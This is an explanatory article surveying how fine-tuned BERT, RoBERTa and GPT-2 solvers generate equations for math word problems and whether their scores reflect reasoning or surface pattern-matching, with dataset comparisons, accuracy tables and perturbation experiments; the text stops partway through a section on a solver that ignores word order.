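# Pretrained language models on arithmetic and math word problems: reasoning or pattern-matching?

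## What is the task, and what would count as reasoning?

A math word problem is a short text that describes some quantities and asks for an unknown one. Schools use them from first grade on, and computer scientists have tried to write programs that solve them since the 1960s. Early programs, such as Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT of 1964, relied on hand-written rules (Sundaram, Gurajada and colleagues, 2022, *Why are NLP Models Fumbling at Elementary Math?*). Statistical methods followed in 2014 and neural networks in 2017. Many later solvers build on pretrained language models, which are networks first trained to predict words in large amounts of general text. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 are the best known in this line of work.

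Pretrained language models do well on the standard test sets of math word problems but often fail when someone changes a problem slightly. This has led to a long debate about whether they work out how the quantities in a problem relate to each other or recognize familiar wording and produce the equation that usually goes with it. The difference matters because a model that relies on familiar wording can score well on the test sets and still fail on a new problem that a ten-year-old would find no harder than the others.

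### From text to answer

Most of these solvers produce an equation, which an ordinary calculator then evaluates. Researchers call this equation generation. *Deep Neural Solver for Math Word Problems* by Wang, Liu and Shi (2017), one of the first papers to do it with a deep network, gives this example: Dan has 5 pens and 3 pencils. Jessica has 4 more pens than Dan and 2 fewer pencils. How many pens and pencils does Jessica have in total?

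Before the network receives this text, a small program replaces each number with a placeholder, in order of appearance: 5 becomes n1, 3 becomes n2, 4 becomes n3 and 2 becomes n4. This is number mapping. The network now has a story in which Dan has n1 pens and n2 pencils, and its job is to output an equation template, meaning an equation with slots where the numbers should be:

x = n1 + n3 + n2 − n4

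The program then puts the numbers back, which gives x = 5 + 4 + 3 − 2, and the calculator returns 10.

The network only produces the template. It chooses the operations and the operands (the numbers that each operation applies to) but doesn't calculate the answer. If Dan had 5,000 pens instead of 5, the network's input would be the same. Its score on this task therefore doesn't depend on whether it can do arithmetic.

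Number mapping also discards the size of the quantities, which a human reader would use. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in their review *Foundation of Intelligence*, describe a solver design that restores this information by linking each larger quantity in the text to the smaller ones, because problems more often call for subtracting a small number from a large one than the reverse. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it relies on what problems are usually like and ignores the particular story. The review also notes that some equations need a number that isn't in the text. To find the pay for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour, a solver has to supply the 60 minutes in an hour itself, so its output vocabulary includes a few such constants.

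The 2017 solver also used five fixed rules to prevent malformed output, such as two operators in a row. Beforehand, a second, smaller network filtered out numbers that didn't belong in the equation, so that in a story that opens with "1 day, 1 girl" neither 1 would get a placeholder. This filter used only a few words around each number and was right 99.1% of the time. Its accuracy is presumably high partly because most numbers in school problems matter, but it also suggests that in this data one can often tell a relevant number from an irrelevant one without following the story.

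### The models

Pretraining adjusts a network's weights on a very large amount of ordinary, unlabeled text until the network is good at predicting hidden words. Fine-tuning then continues the training on examples of one task, in this case thousands of word problems with their templates. Researchers hope that general knowledge of English, such as the fact that giving something away leaves you with less, carries over, so that the model only has to learn how to express it in equations.

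The models supply different halves of a translation system. BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which turn a text into a set of vectors, one for each word or word piece. Each vector can draw on the words to both the left and the right. BERT learned to do this by filling in masked words, and RoBERTa has much the same design but trained for longer on more text. An encoder does not generate text, so solvers that use one need an extra component to produce the equation. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2021), whose *MWPToolkit* runs 17 solvers under the same conditions, add such a component to both models and call the results BERTGen and RoBERTaGen.

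GPT-2 is a decoder. It takes the tokens so far (words or pieces of words), assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. Given a word problem as the start of the text, it generates the template as the continuation. Most recent large chat models are also decoders. BART and T5 have both an encoder and a decoder, pretrained together, which suits a task that amounts to translating English into algebra.

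### The datasets

Six collections of problems recur in this research. Koncel-Kedziorski, Roy and colleagues (2016) pooled several earlier English sets with problems from websites in *MAWPS*. Wang, Liu and Shi gathered Math23K from Chinese education websites because a neural network needed more examples than any public set then offered. Amini, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) built *MathQA* from multiple-choice questions at the level of the GRE and GMAT, the American graduate admission tests. Miao, Liang and Su (2021) introduced ASDiv in *A Diverse Corpus for Evaluating and Developing English Math Word Problem Solvers*, and most experiments use only its arithmetic part, ASDiv-A. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) varied problems from ASDiv-A to make SVAMP, the challenge set in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*,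 by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI, introduced GSM8K, which has solutions in everyday language instead of bare equations.

| Dataset | Language | Problems | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAWPS | English | 3,320 | Simple sums up to pairs of equations | Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues |
| ASDiv-A | English | 1,218 | Elementary-school arithmetic | Miao and colleagues |
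| Math23K | Chinese | 23,161 | Elementary school, one unknown | Wang and colleagues |
| MathQA | English | About 37,000 | Admission tests, 5.3 operations on average | Amini and colleagues |
| SVAMP | English | 1,000 | Up to fourth grade, at most two operations | Patel and colleagues |
| GSM8K | English | 8,500 | Grade school, 2 to 8 steps | Cobbe and colleagues |

A dataset name in the table can refer to more than one version. Patel and colleagues use a version of MAWPS with 2,373 problems, and the MWPToolkit version has 1,987. *Techniques to Improve Neural Math Word Problem Solvers* (2023) lists a subset of MathQA with 16,191 training problems. Scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable, even when the dataset name is the same.

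A more serious difficulty is repetition. If a collection repeats a problem about school play tickets with only the numbers changed, a solver can do well by linking the word "ticket" to one template. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues tested how much this matters, using 514 algebra problems and a solver that picks from the templates in its training data. The solver got 66.8% right on a random half of the problems and 59.9% on a half chosen so that as few problems as possible shared a template.

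In MathQA, the extreme case, Miao and colleagues found that 85% of problems were identical to another in the collection once names, numbers and very common words were removed. They also ran a neural solver on two sets of arithmetic problems. It got 86% right on a cleaned-up part of MathQA, which has admission-test questions, and 68% on ASDiv-A, a set of children's problems they had built to avoid near-duplicates. The MathQA set was larger (3,000 problems against 1,218), so some of the gap may come from the extra training data, but it is hard to believe that the admission-test questions were easier.

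### Two ways to keep score

Equation accuracy is the share of problems where the generated equation matches the reference equation exactly. Answer accuracy is the share where the generated equation evaluates to the right number, even if it differs from the reference equation. Lan and colleagues count an answer as right if it is within 0.00001 of the reference answer, and as wrong if the calculator cannot solve the equation.

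In the problem about Jessica's pens, the reference equation is x = 5 + 4 + 3 − 2, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) note in *Translating a Math Word Problem to an Expression Tree* that x = 5 − 2 + 3 + 4 also gives 10. A model that writes the second equation is marked wrong on equation accuracy but right on answer accuracy. Such cases are common enough to affect results. On Math23K, BERTGen has an equation accuracy of 64.8% and an answer accuracy of 76.6%.

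Answer accuracy is the fairer measure, but it also accepts equations that don't fit the story. For example, x = 4 + (5 − 2) + 3 also yields 10, but it subtracts Jessica's missing pencils from Dan's pens, and the result of that step does not stand for anything. Cobbe and colleagues found the same problem in written-out solutions, some of which reached the right number through faulty steps. Errors in the data can produce the opposite mismatch. Miao and colleagues found that 27% of the annotated formulas in the arithmetic part of MathQA did not give the listed answer, so a solver could reproduce the reference formula perfectly and still get the problem wrong.

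Neither score, then, can tell us how a model arrived at its equation.

### Telling reasoning from pattern-matching

The two views of what solvers do can be tested because they lead to different predictions. If a model works out the relations between the quantities, its answer should change when those relations change and stay the same when only the wording does. It should also be able to handle familiar relations in new combinations. A model that matches patterns should instead rely on surface features of the text, such as a keyword or a familiar sentence structure, and get worse as problems differ more from its training data.

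Patel and colleagues built SVAMP around predictions of this kind. In one of their examples, Jack has 8 pens and Mary has 5. Jack gives 3 pens to Mary, and the question is how many Jack has now. The answer is 8 − 3 = 5. If the question is about Mary instead, the answer is 5 + 3 = 8. If Mary gives the 3 pens to Jack, he ends up with 8 + 3 = 11. Both changes leave nearly every word the same but alter the equation. Mentioning the gift before the starting amounts makes the text look quite different, but the answer is still 5. Adding a distractor, which is information irrelevant to the answer, also changes the text without changing the answer.

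Testing the prediction about new combinations requires a different set-up, in which the experimenter controls what the model has seen in training. Wang and colleagues did a simple version in 2017. Their baseline was a program that only pattern-matches, by finding the training problem with the most similar wording and copying its template. On Math23K it got 47.2% right, against 58.1% for their neural network. They then split the data again so that no template in the test set appeared in training. The copying program's accuracy fell to 29.2% (it did not fall to zero because a problem often has more than one workable template). The network's accuracy also fell, but only to 47.5%. The training set was about as large as before, so a shortage of examples does not explain the drop. The network was therefore doing something that copying cannot do, but it also relied on templates it had seen in training.

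People do not always pass such tests. In mathematics education, the standard account is that a good solver first builds a situation model, a mental picture of the story, and then turns it into mathematics. Many students skip the first step and go straight from numbers and keywords to an equation. In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) describe a 1980 French study in which researchers asked first- and second-graders the age of a captain whose ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats. About 78% of the children combined the numbers and gave an age. This shortcut mostly works on ordinary school problems, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a child or a model is reasoning.

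The better experiments therefore include people and compare the kinds of mistakes that people and models make. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) does this with riddles. In a well-known one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday (Friday is the horse). The researchers changed a few words so that the cowboy leaves on Monday and there is no trick. Nine large models, running without extended reasoning, correctly answered 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones, while people got 50.5% and 80.5%. The more closely a model could recite a riddle from memory, the better it did on the original and the worse on the altered version. Riddles aren't arithmetic, and models that reason at length before answering might do better. But the design applies directly to word problems. Researchers can keep a problem looking the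 same, change what it requires, and check whether the model's answer fits the new problem or the familiar one.

A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and whether it computes those probabilities with something like a lookup table or something like addition is a question for experiments. Some researchers think that the way language models work already settles it. Strohmaier and colleagues argue that a model given "three plus two is" does not calculate, and has merely learned that "five" usually comes next. This seems too quick, because it describes only what the network outputs.

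There are also positions between the two views, because the patterns a solver uses can be more or less abstract. A crude solver might multiply whenever it finds the word "every". A less crude one might treat "gave away 3" and "lost 3" as interchangeable. A more abstract one might have a general pattern for transfers, in which one owner starts with X, hands over Y and keeps X − Y, whoever the owner is and whatever the goods are. Rule-based programs like STUDENT used patterns of roughly this last kind. They were literally matching patterns, but a program with a good transfer pattern would get Jack and Mary right in every version above. Once a pattern is abstract enough, using it correctly looks much like reasoning about the problem.

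Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) make this precise in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. Take a task with three input symbols, where a hidden rule f1 combines the first two into an intermediate result and a second rule f2 combines that result with the third:

f(x1, x2, x3) = f2(f1(x1, x2), x3)

Suppose that, in the training examples, two different opening pairs of symbols gave the same output whenever they were followed by the same third symbol. A learner can then treat the pairs as equivalent and swap one for the other in a new input. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalizing by such swaps. A learner's coverage is the set of all inputs it can reach from its training examples through chains of swaps. Pattern matching gives the learner no basis for predicting the output for inputs outside that set.

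They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on tasks like this, using random tables for f1 and f2 so that no other regularity could help. Outside the coverage, the models stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long they were trained. Inside it, they learned an input faster the more often the training data had shown the relevant pairs to be equivalent. The internal vectors for pairs with the same intermediate result ended up close together, so the network had formed something like a variable for a quantity that never appears in its input or output. One would hope to find such a variable in a model that reasons, but here pattern matching alone produced it.

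In practice, then, the two ends of the range differ in how widely a model's patterns apply. Chang and colleagues could compute exactly where the patterns stopped applying because they had made up the task and knew every training example. Nobody can do this for a model trained on billions of words of ordinary text, so researchers who work with word problems have to search for the limit by changing and recombining problems until the model gets them wrong.

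## How well do fine-tuned GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa generate equations?

How well these models do on ordinary problems, ones not altered to trick a model, depends a lot on the dataset. Lan and colleagues compared 17 solvers in 2021. RoBERTaGen had the highest answer accuracy on two of the four main datasets, while GPT-2 came last on one of them, behind solvers with no pretraining. Much larger models have since replaced these solvers, but researchers know exactly which word problems they were fine-tuned on, which makes it easier to work out where their accuracy came from.

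### From a pretrained network to an equation

BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 are Transformers, a type of network built around an operation called attention. Attention updates each token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens, and training determines how much each one contributes.

BERTGen and RoBERTaGen pair the pretrained encoder with a Transformer decoder. The encoder processes the whole problem once. The decoder then produces the template one token at a time, attending at each step to the encoder's vectors and the tokens it has already produced. Lan and colleagues list the decoder only as a Transformer, while *Learning to Reason Deductively* (Jie, Li and Lu, 2022) describes it as a second copy of BERT or RoBERTa. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used software library, explains how to build a text generator the second way, with both halves starting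 from BERT's pretrained weights. In either case, the decoder has to learn from the word problems how to write templates, since ordinary text contains hardly any.

GPT-2 has no separate encoder and continues the problem with the template. Its attention only goes backwards, so a token's vector can't depend on later text, and the question usually comes last. If Jack has 8 pens and Mary has 5, GPT-2's vector for the 8 is the same whether the question is about Jack or Mary, whereas BERT's vector for the 8 can depend on the question.

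Training works in much the same way for all three. Each problem P in the training data has a reference template S, made up of tokens s1 to sm. The model assigns a probability to each token, given the problem and the reference tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole template:

Pr(S | P) = Pr(s1 | P) × Pr(s2 | P, s1) × … × Pr(sm | P, s1, …, sm−1)

Training tries to minimize the loss, which is the average of −log Pr(S | P) over the training problems. Shen, Yin and colleagues (2021) give this formula for their own solver in *Generate & Rank*. In one of their examples, 12 workers take 25 days to finish a project, and the problem is to find how many workers could finish it in 20 days. The template is n1 × n2 / n3, and the answer is 15.

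This loss fits mathematics imperfectly. The template n2 × n1 / n3 is as correct as the reference, but any probability the model gives it leaves less for the reference. A wrong operator makes the answer wrong but affects only one factor in the product. Scarlatos and Lan (2023), in *Tree-Based Representation and Generation of Natural and Mathematical Language*, found that GPT-2 sometimes produced an equation close to the reference but with a wrong operator.

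Small errors also accumulate. Suppose a model gets each token right 95% of the time. An equation with one operation has three tokens, so the model gets the whole equation right about 86% of the time. With five operations and eleven tokens, that drops to 57%. A solver's accuracy can therefore fall on longer problems even if no single step is harder.

### The comparison

Lan and colleagues split each of Math23K, MAWPS and ASDiv-A into five parts and tested each solver on every part after training it on the other four. SVAMP comes with 3,138 training problems from other collections and 1,000 test problems of its own.

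The table gives answer accuracy in percent for the three pretrained models and three solvers without pretraining. The solver labeled Transformer starts from random weights. AttSeq is an older recurrent network, which processes a text word by word and keeps a running summary. Graph2Tree has some information about quantities and equations built into its design. MAWPS-s is the toolkit's selection of MAWPS problems that need only one equation.

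| Solver | Pretrained | Math23K | MAWPS-s | ASDiv-A | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTGen | Yes | 76.6 | 86.9 | 71.5 | 24.8 |
| RoBERTaGen | Yes | 76.9 | 88.4 | 72.1 | 30.3 |
| GPT-2 | Yes | 74.3 | 75.9 | 61.4 | 25.7 |
| Transformer | No | 61.5 | 85.6 | 59.3 | 20.7 |
| AttSeq | No | 68.7 | 87.0 | 68.3 | 25.4 |
| Graph2Tree | No | 75.3 | 85.6 | 75.3 | 35.0 |

MWPToolkit's project page describes its pretrained models as a "simple implementation", so BERT can score higher than it does here. The scores can still be used to estimate how much pretraining contributes. The next table shows the gain in percentage points over the Transformer and over AttSeq.

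| Gain | Math23K | MAWPS-s | ASDiv-A | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTGen over Transformer | +15.1 | +1.3 | +12.2 | +4.1 |
| RoBERTaGen over Transformer | +15.4 | +2.8 | +12.8 | +9.6 |
| GPT-2 over Transformer | +12.8 | −9.7 | +2.1 | +5.0 |
| BERTGen over AttSeq | +7.9 | −0.1 | +3.2 | −0.6 |
| RoBERTaGen over AttSeq | +8.2 | +1.4 | +3.8 | +4.9 |
| GPT-2 over AttSeq | +5.6 | −11.1 | −6.9 | +0.3 |

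How much pretraining appears to help depends on the baseline. BERTGen beats a Transformer that starts from random weights by 15 points on Math23K, but that Transformer is one of the weakest solvers in the comparison, probably because such networks need a lot of data. Part of pretraining's benefit is that it makes up for this weakness. AttSeq copes better with a few thousand examples, and against it BERTGen's gain shrinks to 8 points on Math23K and disappears on SVAMP. The Transformer is the natural baseline for measuring what pretraining does to a network of roughly this design, but AttSeq is a harder and more informative test of whether general knowledge of language helps with word problems.

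Solvers have little room to improve on MAWPS-s. Jie and colleagues found that 97% of MAWPS problems need only one or two operations, and many share a template, so a recurrent network trained on fewer than 2,000 problems already gets 87% right. RoBERTaGen also eliminates a smaller share of the Transformer's errors on MAWPS-s (19%) than on Math23K (40%) or ASDiv-A (31%), which limited room alone doesn't explain. Knowing more English presumably adds little if a solver can get most answers from familiar wording.

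ASDiv-A is the opposite case, because a network without pretraining has to learn both what the words mean and how to write equations from a small and deliberately varied set of problems. The gain is also large on Math23K, where the reason is less obvious because the dataset has over 23,000 problems. Its problems are more varied in structure than those in MAWPS, and many need three or more operations, so perhaps even that many examples are too few without pretraining.

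On SVAMP all the scores are low, mainly because shortcuts that work on the training problems fail on its altered problems. It is also the only one of the four datasets where the choice between BERT and RoBERTa matters much. RoBERTaGen leads BERTGen by 5.5 points on SVAMP, but by only 1.5 on MAWPS-s, 0.6 on ASDiv-A and 0.3 on Math23K. Since the two models differ mainly in the amount of pretraining, it seems that better pretraining helps mostly where familiar wording is misleading, and that the standard test sets barely show the benefit.

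GPT-2's result on MAWPS-s is strange because the toolkit's AttSeq, which also works through the problem in one direction, does 11 points better. Backward-only attention may hurt GPT-2, but it doesn't seem enough to explain the gap. GPT-2 may also need more examples than the others to learn the format of the equations.

Equation accuracy and answer accuracy also differ on this dataset, MAWPS-s. For six of the solvers, including BERTGen, RoBERTaGen and AttSeq, answer accuracy is 7 to 8 points higher. For the other eleven, including GPT-2, the difference is less than one point. The split is so clean that it seems to come from how the toolkit writes equations for different solvers, and to have little to do with mathematical skill. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking, as when GTS, a tree-based solver, beats BERTGen on equations (83.5% to 79.0%) but loses on answers (84.1% to 86.9%).

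### Problems that need several equations

Some word problems have two unknowns. Lan and colleagues give the example of Jerome, who buys 12 CDs for $82, some at $7.50 and the rest at $6.50. The equations are 7.5x + 6.5y = 82 and x + y = 12, so x = 4 and y = 8. The toolkit joins the equations into one sequence, with a special token between them, so that the same solvers can handle such problems.

Lan and colleagues used two datasets of this kind. Draw1K has 1,000 problems in English, 745 of which need several equations. HMWP has 5,491 problems in Chinese, most of which need only one equation, while 1,789 need several. GPT-2 had the best score of all 17 solvers on HMWP, with 49.0%, but came thirteenth on Draw1K, with 31.5%. BERTGen scored 39.5% on HMWP and 35.0% on Draw1K, and RoBERTaGen scored 41.0% and 34.9%. AttSeq beat both on each dataset, with 44.7% and 41.2%. What BERT and RoBERTa had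 learned from general text didn't make up for the difficulty of writing a system of equations.

Lan and colleagues were surprised by GPT-2's lead on HMWP and did not explain it. The result is consistent with GPT-2 needing more examples. Across the six datasets, GPT-2 ranked thirteenth or lower on the three with fewer than 2,000 problems and did better on the three with more. But the two largest datasets, HMWP and Math23K, are also the only two in Chinese, so the effects of language and size are hard to separate. Scarlatos and Lan fine-tuned GPT-2 on Math23K after translating it into English with Google Translate, and it solved only 54.6% of the problems, against 74.3% in the toolkit. The lower score may not be due to language, though, because the translations were imperfect and the equations contained the actual numbers instead of placeholders, which gave the model more chances to make mistakes.

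### What structure adds

Graph2Tree learns only from its training problems, yet it beats all three pretrained models on ASDiv-A and SVAMP and comes close to the best of them on Math23K. It has two advantages. Before training, a program links each number to the words that describe it and each larger number to the smaller ones, so the solver keeps some information about size. It also has a tree decoder, which builds the equation from the top down. For the workers' problem, a tree decoder first chooses the division sign, then puts n1 × n2 on its left and n3 on its right. The equation is complete when every operator has two operands.

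Writing an equation as a tree guarantees that it is well formed, but the tree probably helps more by keeping track of which part of the calculation each number belongs to. mBART, a version of BART pretrained on 25 languages, writes equations as plain sequences, and Shen and colleagues found that 99.9% of them were valid. It still scored lower than Graph2Tree on MAWPS (80.1% against 83.7%).

Pretraining and tree decoders complement each other. On Math23K, AttSeq, which has neither, gets 68.7%. GTS, which has a tree decoder but no pretraining, gets 74.2%, and BERTGen, which has pretraining but no tree, gets 76.6%. *MWP-BERT* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) puts BERT in front of the GTS decoder and reaches 82.0%. (*Seeking Patterns, Not just Memorizing Procedures* (2021) also combines BERT with a tree decoder.) The separate gains over AttSeq, 5.5 and 7.9 points, add up to almost exactly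 the combined gain of 13.3. The match is partly luck, because these solvers differ in other ways, but the combined gain would be much smaller if pretraining and the tree fixed the same mistakes.

Scarlatos and Lan gave GPT-2 some of the same help. Their version, MathGPT, receives each token's position in the equation tree, and a set of rules blocks any token that would make the equation invalid. It solved 60.3% of the translated Math23K problems, while plain GPT-2 solved 54.6%. Both figures are low for this dataset. MathGPT had also trained on mathematical Wikipedia articles, but plain GPT-2 solved only 54.0% after training on the same articles, so the improvement came from the changes to the model and not from the additional text.

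### Learning from near misses

*Generate & Rank* addresses the weakness of the training loss, which penalizes an almost correct equation only slightly. Shen and colleagues first fine-tuned mBART in the usual way, which gave 80.8% on the public Math23K test set. The model then generated ten candidate equations for each training problem, and a program calculated each one and labeled it right or wrong. The program also made slightly wrong equations from the reference equations by changing an operator or a number, adding or deleting a step, or swapping two operands. Shen and colleagues then trained the model jointly to generate equations and to tell right ones from wrong ones. The program renewed the examples after every pass through the data. For a new problem, the solver generates ten equations and outputs the one it ranks highest.

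This raised accuracy to 85.4%. More than half of the gain came from the joint training alone, since the model still got 83.4% when it skipped the ranking and output its first choice. When Shen and colleagues used random equations from the training data as the wrong examples, accuracy was 75.2%, lower than if they had never added a ranker.

Most of the improvement was on longer problems. Accuracy rose from 90.2% to 90.8% for equations with one operation, from 71.2% to 79.1% for three, and from 41.2% to 58.8% for five, though only 34 of the 1,000 test problems had five. One would expect this if long equations usually fail because of a single mistake. Shen and colleagues also suggest that ranking may be a better way to learn mathematical knowledge, because accuracy rose on geometry. But their percentages amount to one more correct answer in each of three small geometry categories, which is too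 little evidence to support this.

The ranker learned to rank equations higher when they give the right number, whether or not their steps fit the story. Its ranking can therefore improve without it better capturing how the quantities relate.

### Building the equation pair by pair

Jie and colleagues instead built a solver that predicts the relations between quantities. It starts with a list of the quantities in the text plus a few constants and repeatedly combines two of them, rather than writing an equation from left to right or from the top down.

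RoBERTa (or BERT) first supplies a vector q for each quantity. For every pair of quantities and every operation, a small network computes a vector for the result:

e = FFN_op([q_i, q_j, q_i ∘ q_j])

Here q_i ∘ q_j is the entrywise product of the two vectors, and FFN_op is a network with separate weights for each operation. The solver scores each possible combination, carries out the highest-scoring one and adds the result to the list of quantities. It then updates the vectors of the existing quantities based on this step, and either stops or continues. In training, the loss at each step is the gap between the highest score and the score of the correct combination.

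In one example, a division has remainder 8, and the divisor is both 6 times the quotient and 3 more than three times the remainder. The problem asks for the dividend. The solver can compute the divisor with 8 × 3 = 24 and 24 + 3 = 27, the quotient with 27 ÷ 6 = 4.5, and the dividend with 27 × 4.5 = 121.5 and 121.5 + 8 = 129.5. It computes 27 once and uses it twice, whereas a tree decoder would have to generate 8 × 3 + 3 in two separate places.

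With RoBERTa, the deductive solver got 92.0% on MAWPS, 85.1% on the public Math23K test set and 47.3% on SVAMP. The best earlier result on SVAMP was 43.8%, from Patel and colleagues' combination of RoBERTa and Graph2Tree. Nearly all of the improvement was on two-operation problems, where accuracy rose from 17.8% to 32.1%, while accuracy on one-operation problems stayed at 52%. Part of the improvement came from outside knowledge. Jie and colleagues had noticed that SVAMP equations never combine a quantity with itself or have a negative intermediate result, and ruling out such steps added 2.3 points with RoBERTa and 7 with BERT.

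They later replaced RoBERTa with versions of DeBERTa, a newer encoder, and kept the training problems and the rest of the solver the same. In these runs, which allowed a quantity to combine with itself, the score on SVAMP rose from 48.9% with RoBERTa to 55.6% with the base DeBERTa and 63.6% with the largest one. These gains are stronger evidence than the gap between BERTGen and RoBERTaGen that pretraining can make a model less dependent on the patterns in a small set of word problems.

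One advantage of this design is that people can follow the steps. In one problem, Xiaoli and Xiaoqiang type a manuscript at speeds in the ratio 5:3, and Xiaoli types 1,400 more words. The reference solution divides 1,400 by the difference between 5/8 and 3/8. The solver divided 1,400 by 5 − 3 and multiplied the result by 5 + 3, which is correct and arguably neater. Of three people who tried the problem, two used the reference method and one used the solver's.

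In a less encouraging example, an orchard has 255 apple trees, and planting another 35 pear trees would make the number of pear trees equal to the number of apple trees. The problem asks how many rows of 20 the pear trees would fill, and the reference answer is (255 − 35) ÷ 20 = 11. The solver added 35 instead and got 14.5 rows. It had given the addition a probability of 0.068 and the subtraction 0.062. When Jie and colleagues rewrote the sentence to say that there are 35 fewer pear trees than apple trees, the solver gave the subtraction the higher probability, 0.067 to 0.061.

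They present this as a sign that the solver is interpretable, and the faulty step is easy to find. But the relation between the two numbers of trees is the same in both versions. Only the wording changed, and "planting another 35" sounds like addition. The visible steps show what the solver calculated, but it may still have chosen each step based on surface features.

### Pretraining on numbers

Liang and colleagues kept the tree decoder and changed the pretraining. Huang and colleagues note that BERT's general training makes it relatively insensitive to quantities. Number mapping then removes the numbers themselves. Liang and colleagues therefore gave MWP-BERT a second round of pretraining on word problems, adding seven tasks about numbers to the usual prediction of masked words.

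Two of these tasks need only the text. The model counts the numbers in a problem and decides whether each is a whole number. Three more use the answer. The model predicts whether the answer is a whole number, whether each number in the text is of the same type as the answer, and whether it is larger. The last two use the reference equation. For a pair of numbers, the model predicts which operation connects them and the difference between their depths in the equation tree.

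MWP-BERT became much better at these tasks. It identified the operation between two numbers 87% of the time, compared with 50% for ordinary BERT. But accuracy at solving problems rose only from 83.8% to 84.7% on the public Math23K test set and from 75.1% to 76.2% on MathQA, even though choosing operations is most of the job. Presumably ordinary BERT learns most of the same things during fine-tuning.

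Even the small gain on Math23K is uncertain because test problems may have leaked into the pretraining data. Much of that data came from Ape-210k, a collection of 210,488 Chinese problems that includes almost all of Math23K. Liang and colleagues left the duplicates out of a cleaned set of 81,225 problems, but by their counts, all the other 129,263 problems went into a second set, which they also used for pretraining. If so, MWP-BERT had already trained on the text of Math23K test problems, and perhaps on their answers, though not on their equations.

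Additional training problems helped far more. When Liang and colleagues trained on Math23K and the cleaned set together, ordinary BERT with the tree decoder rose from 83.8% to 89.4%, and MWP-BERT reached 91.2%. They compare this with 87% for people and call MWP-BERT the first solver to do better. Even GTS, which has no pretraining, rose from 75.6% to 81.4%. Removing duplicates doesn't necessarily remove problems that have the same story with different numbers, so some of the gain may come from repetition.

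The next table compares the designs' answer accuracy, in percent, on Math23K without the additional problems, for both the five-part rotation and the public test set.

| Solver | Pretrained model | What it adds | Five-part rotation | Public test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTGen | BERT | Plain decoder | 76.6 | Not reported |
| mBART | mBART | Nothing | 80.0 | 80.8 |
| BERT with GTS decoder | BERT | Tree decoder | 82.0 | 83.8 |
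| MWP-BERT | BERT | Tree decoder, number tasks | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| Deductive solver | RoBERTa | Steps over pairs of quantities | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| Generate & Rank | mBART | Ranking of candidates | 84.3 | 85.4 |

The methods in the last four rows have little in common, but their scores are within about two points of each other. Training ordinary BERT with a tree decoder on more problems of the same kind raised its score by 5.6 points, more than the spread among these methods. We would expect this gain from a solver that relies on having seen similar problems in training, but almost any model improves with more training data.

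### What replaced these solvers

Large pretrained models were already displacing this line of work by early 2023, when Scarlatos and Lan described them as the state of the art and noted that they could write step-by-step solutions. Some researchers combined the two approaches for a while. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Bengali Math Word Problem Solving* (2025) describes a system in which GPT-3 rewrote each problem in several ways, a solver based on DeBERTa answered every version, and the most common answer became the final one. The system scored 63.5% on SVAMP. The Bengali work itself relies on large models and chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer.

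OpenCodePapers' leaderboard *math word problem solving on math23k* lists GPT-4, with a specially designed prompt, at 94.3% in October 2024, compared with 85.4% for Generate & Rank. On MAWPS, HyperAI's *Math Word Problem Solving On Mawps* lists a 70-billion-parameter model that writes program code, with a score of 95.7%, and the deductive solver with RoBERTa, with 92%. The gain is small for a model hundreds of times larger, but MAWPS left little room for improvement. The more important change is that the newer models take the problem with its actual numbers, need no fixed set of templates, and also have to do the arithmetic unless they hand it to a program.

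## Do these solvers read the problem or react to familiar words?

A solver can score well on MAWPS or ASDiv-A without using everything in the problem. Patel and colleagues removed first the question and then the word order, both of which a reader would need, and solvers still produced the right equation for most problems. They then built SVAMP to test solvers on problems where familiar wording suggests the wrong equation.

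The main tests used two tree-based solvers, GTS and Graph2Tree, and a recurrent network that writes equations from left to right. In most of the tests, a pretrained RoBERTa supplied the word vectors, and the rest of each solver learned from word problems alone.

### Deleting the question

Patel and colleagues trained each solver on complete problems, then deleted the question from the test problems. A solver might be given a story in which Jack had 142 pencils and gave 31 to Dorothy, and have to produce an equation with no indication of what to find. The table shows answer accuracy in percent, including results for a solver that can't use word order and a baseline that always gives the most common template.

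| Solver | Missing information | MAWPS | ASDiv-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph2Tree | None | 88.7 | 82.2 |
| Graph2Tree | Question | 77.7 | 64.4 |
| GTS | Question | 76.2 | 60.7 |
| Recurrent network | Question | 77.4 | 58.7 |
| Order-blind model | Word order | 77.9 | 51.2 |
| Most common template | Whole problem | 17.7 | 21.2 |

Graph2Tree still solved 77.7% of MAWPS problems and 64.4% of ASDiv-A problems with the question removed. The baseline is far lower, so the solver must be getting a lot of information from the story.

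Patel and colleagues conclude that the solvers use shallow heuristics, rules that link surface features, such as a keyword, to an answer without using the relations between quantities. This is plausible, but a solver that represented the story perfectly could also do well by guessing the missing question. If Jack had 142 pencils and gave away 31, most people would guess that the question is how many he has left. Patel and colleagues give no score for people, so it is hard to tell how much of the 64.4% goes beyond sensible guessing.

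Graph2Tree does use the question when it has it. Without the question, it missed about 22% of the MAWPS problems, but it solved 71% of these once the question was restored. On ASDiv-A, it solved 63% of the problems it had missed. Patel and colleagues stress that most of the solver's correct answers are on problems it can also solve without the question, but this is largely because these datasets contain so many problems that don't require it.

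### A solver that cannot use word order

To test whether word order matters to the solver, Patel and colleagues replaced the recurrent network's encoder with a small network that processes each word separately. The decoder starts from the average of the resulting vectors and can then attend to individual words. The decoder therefore gets the same information from "Jack gave Mary pens" and "Mary gave Jack pens".

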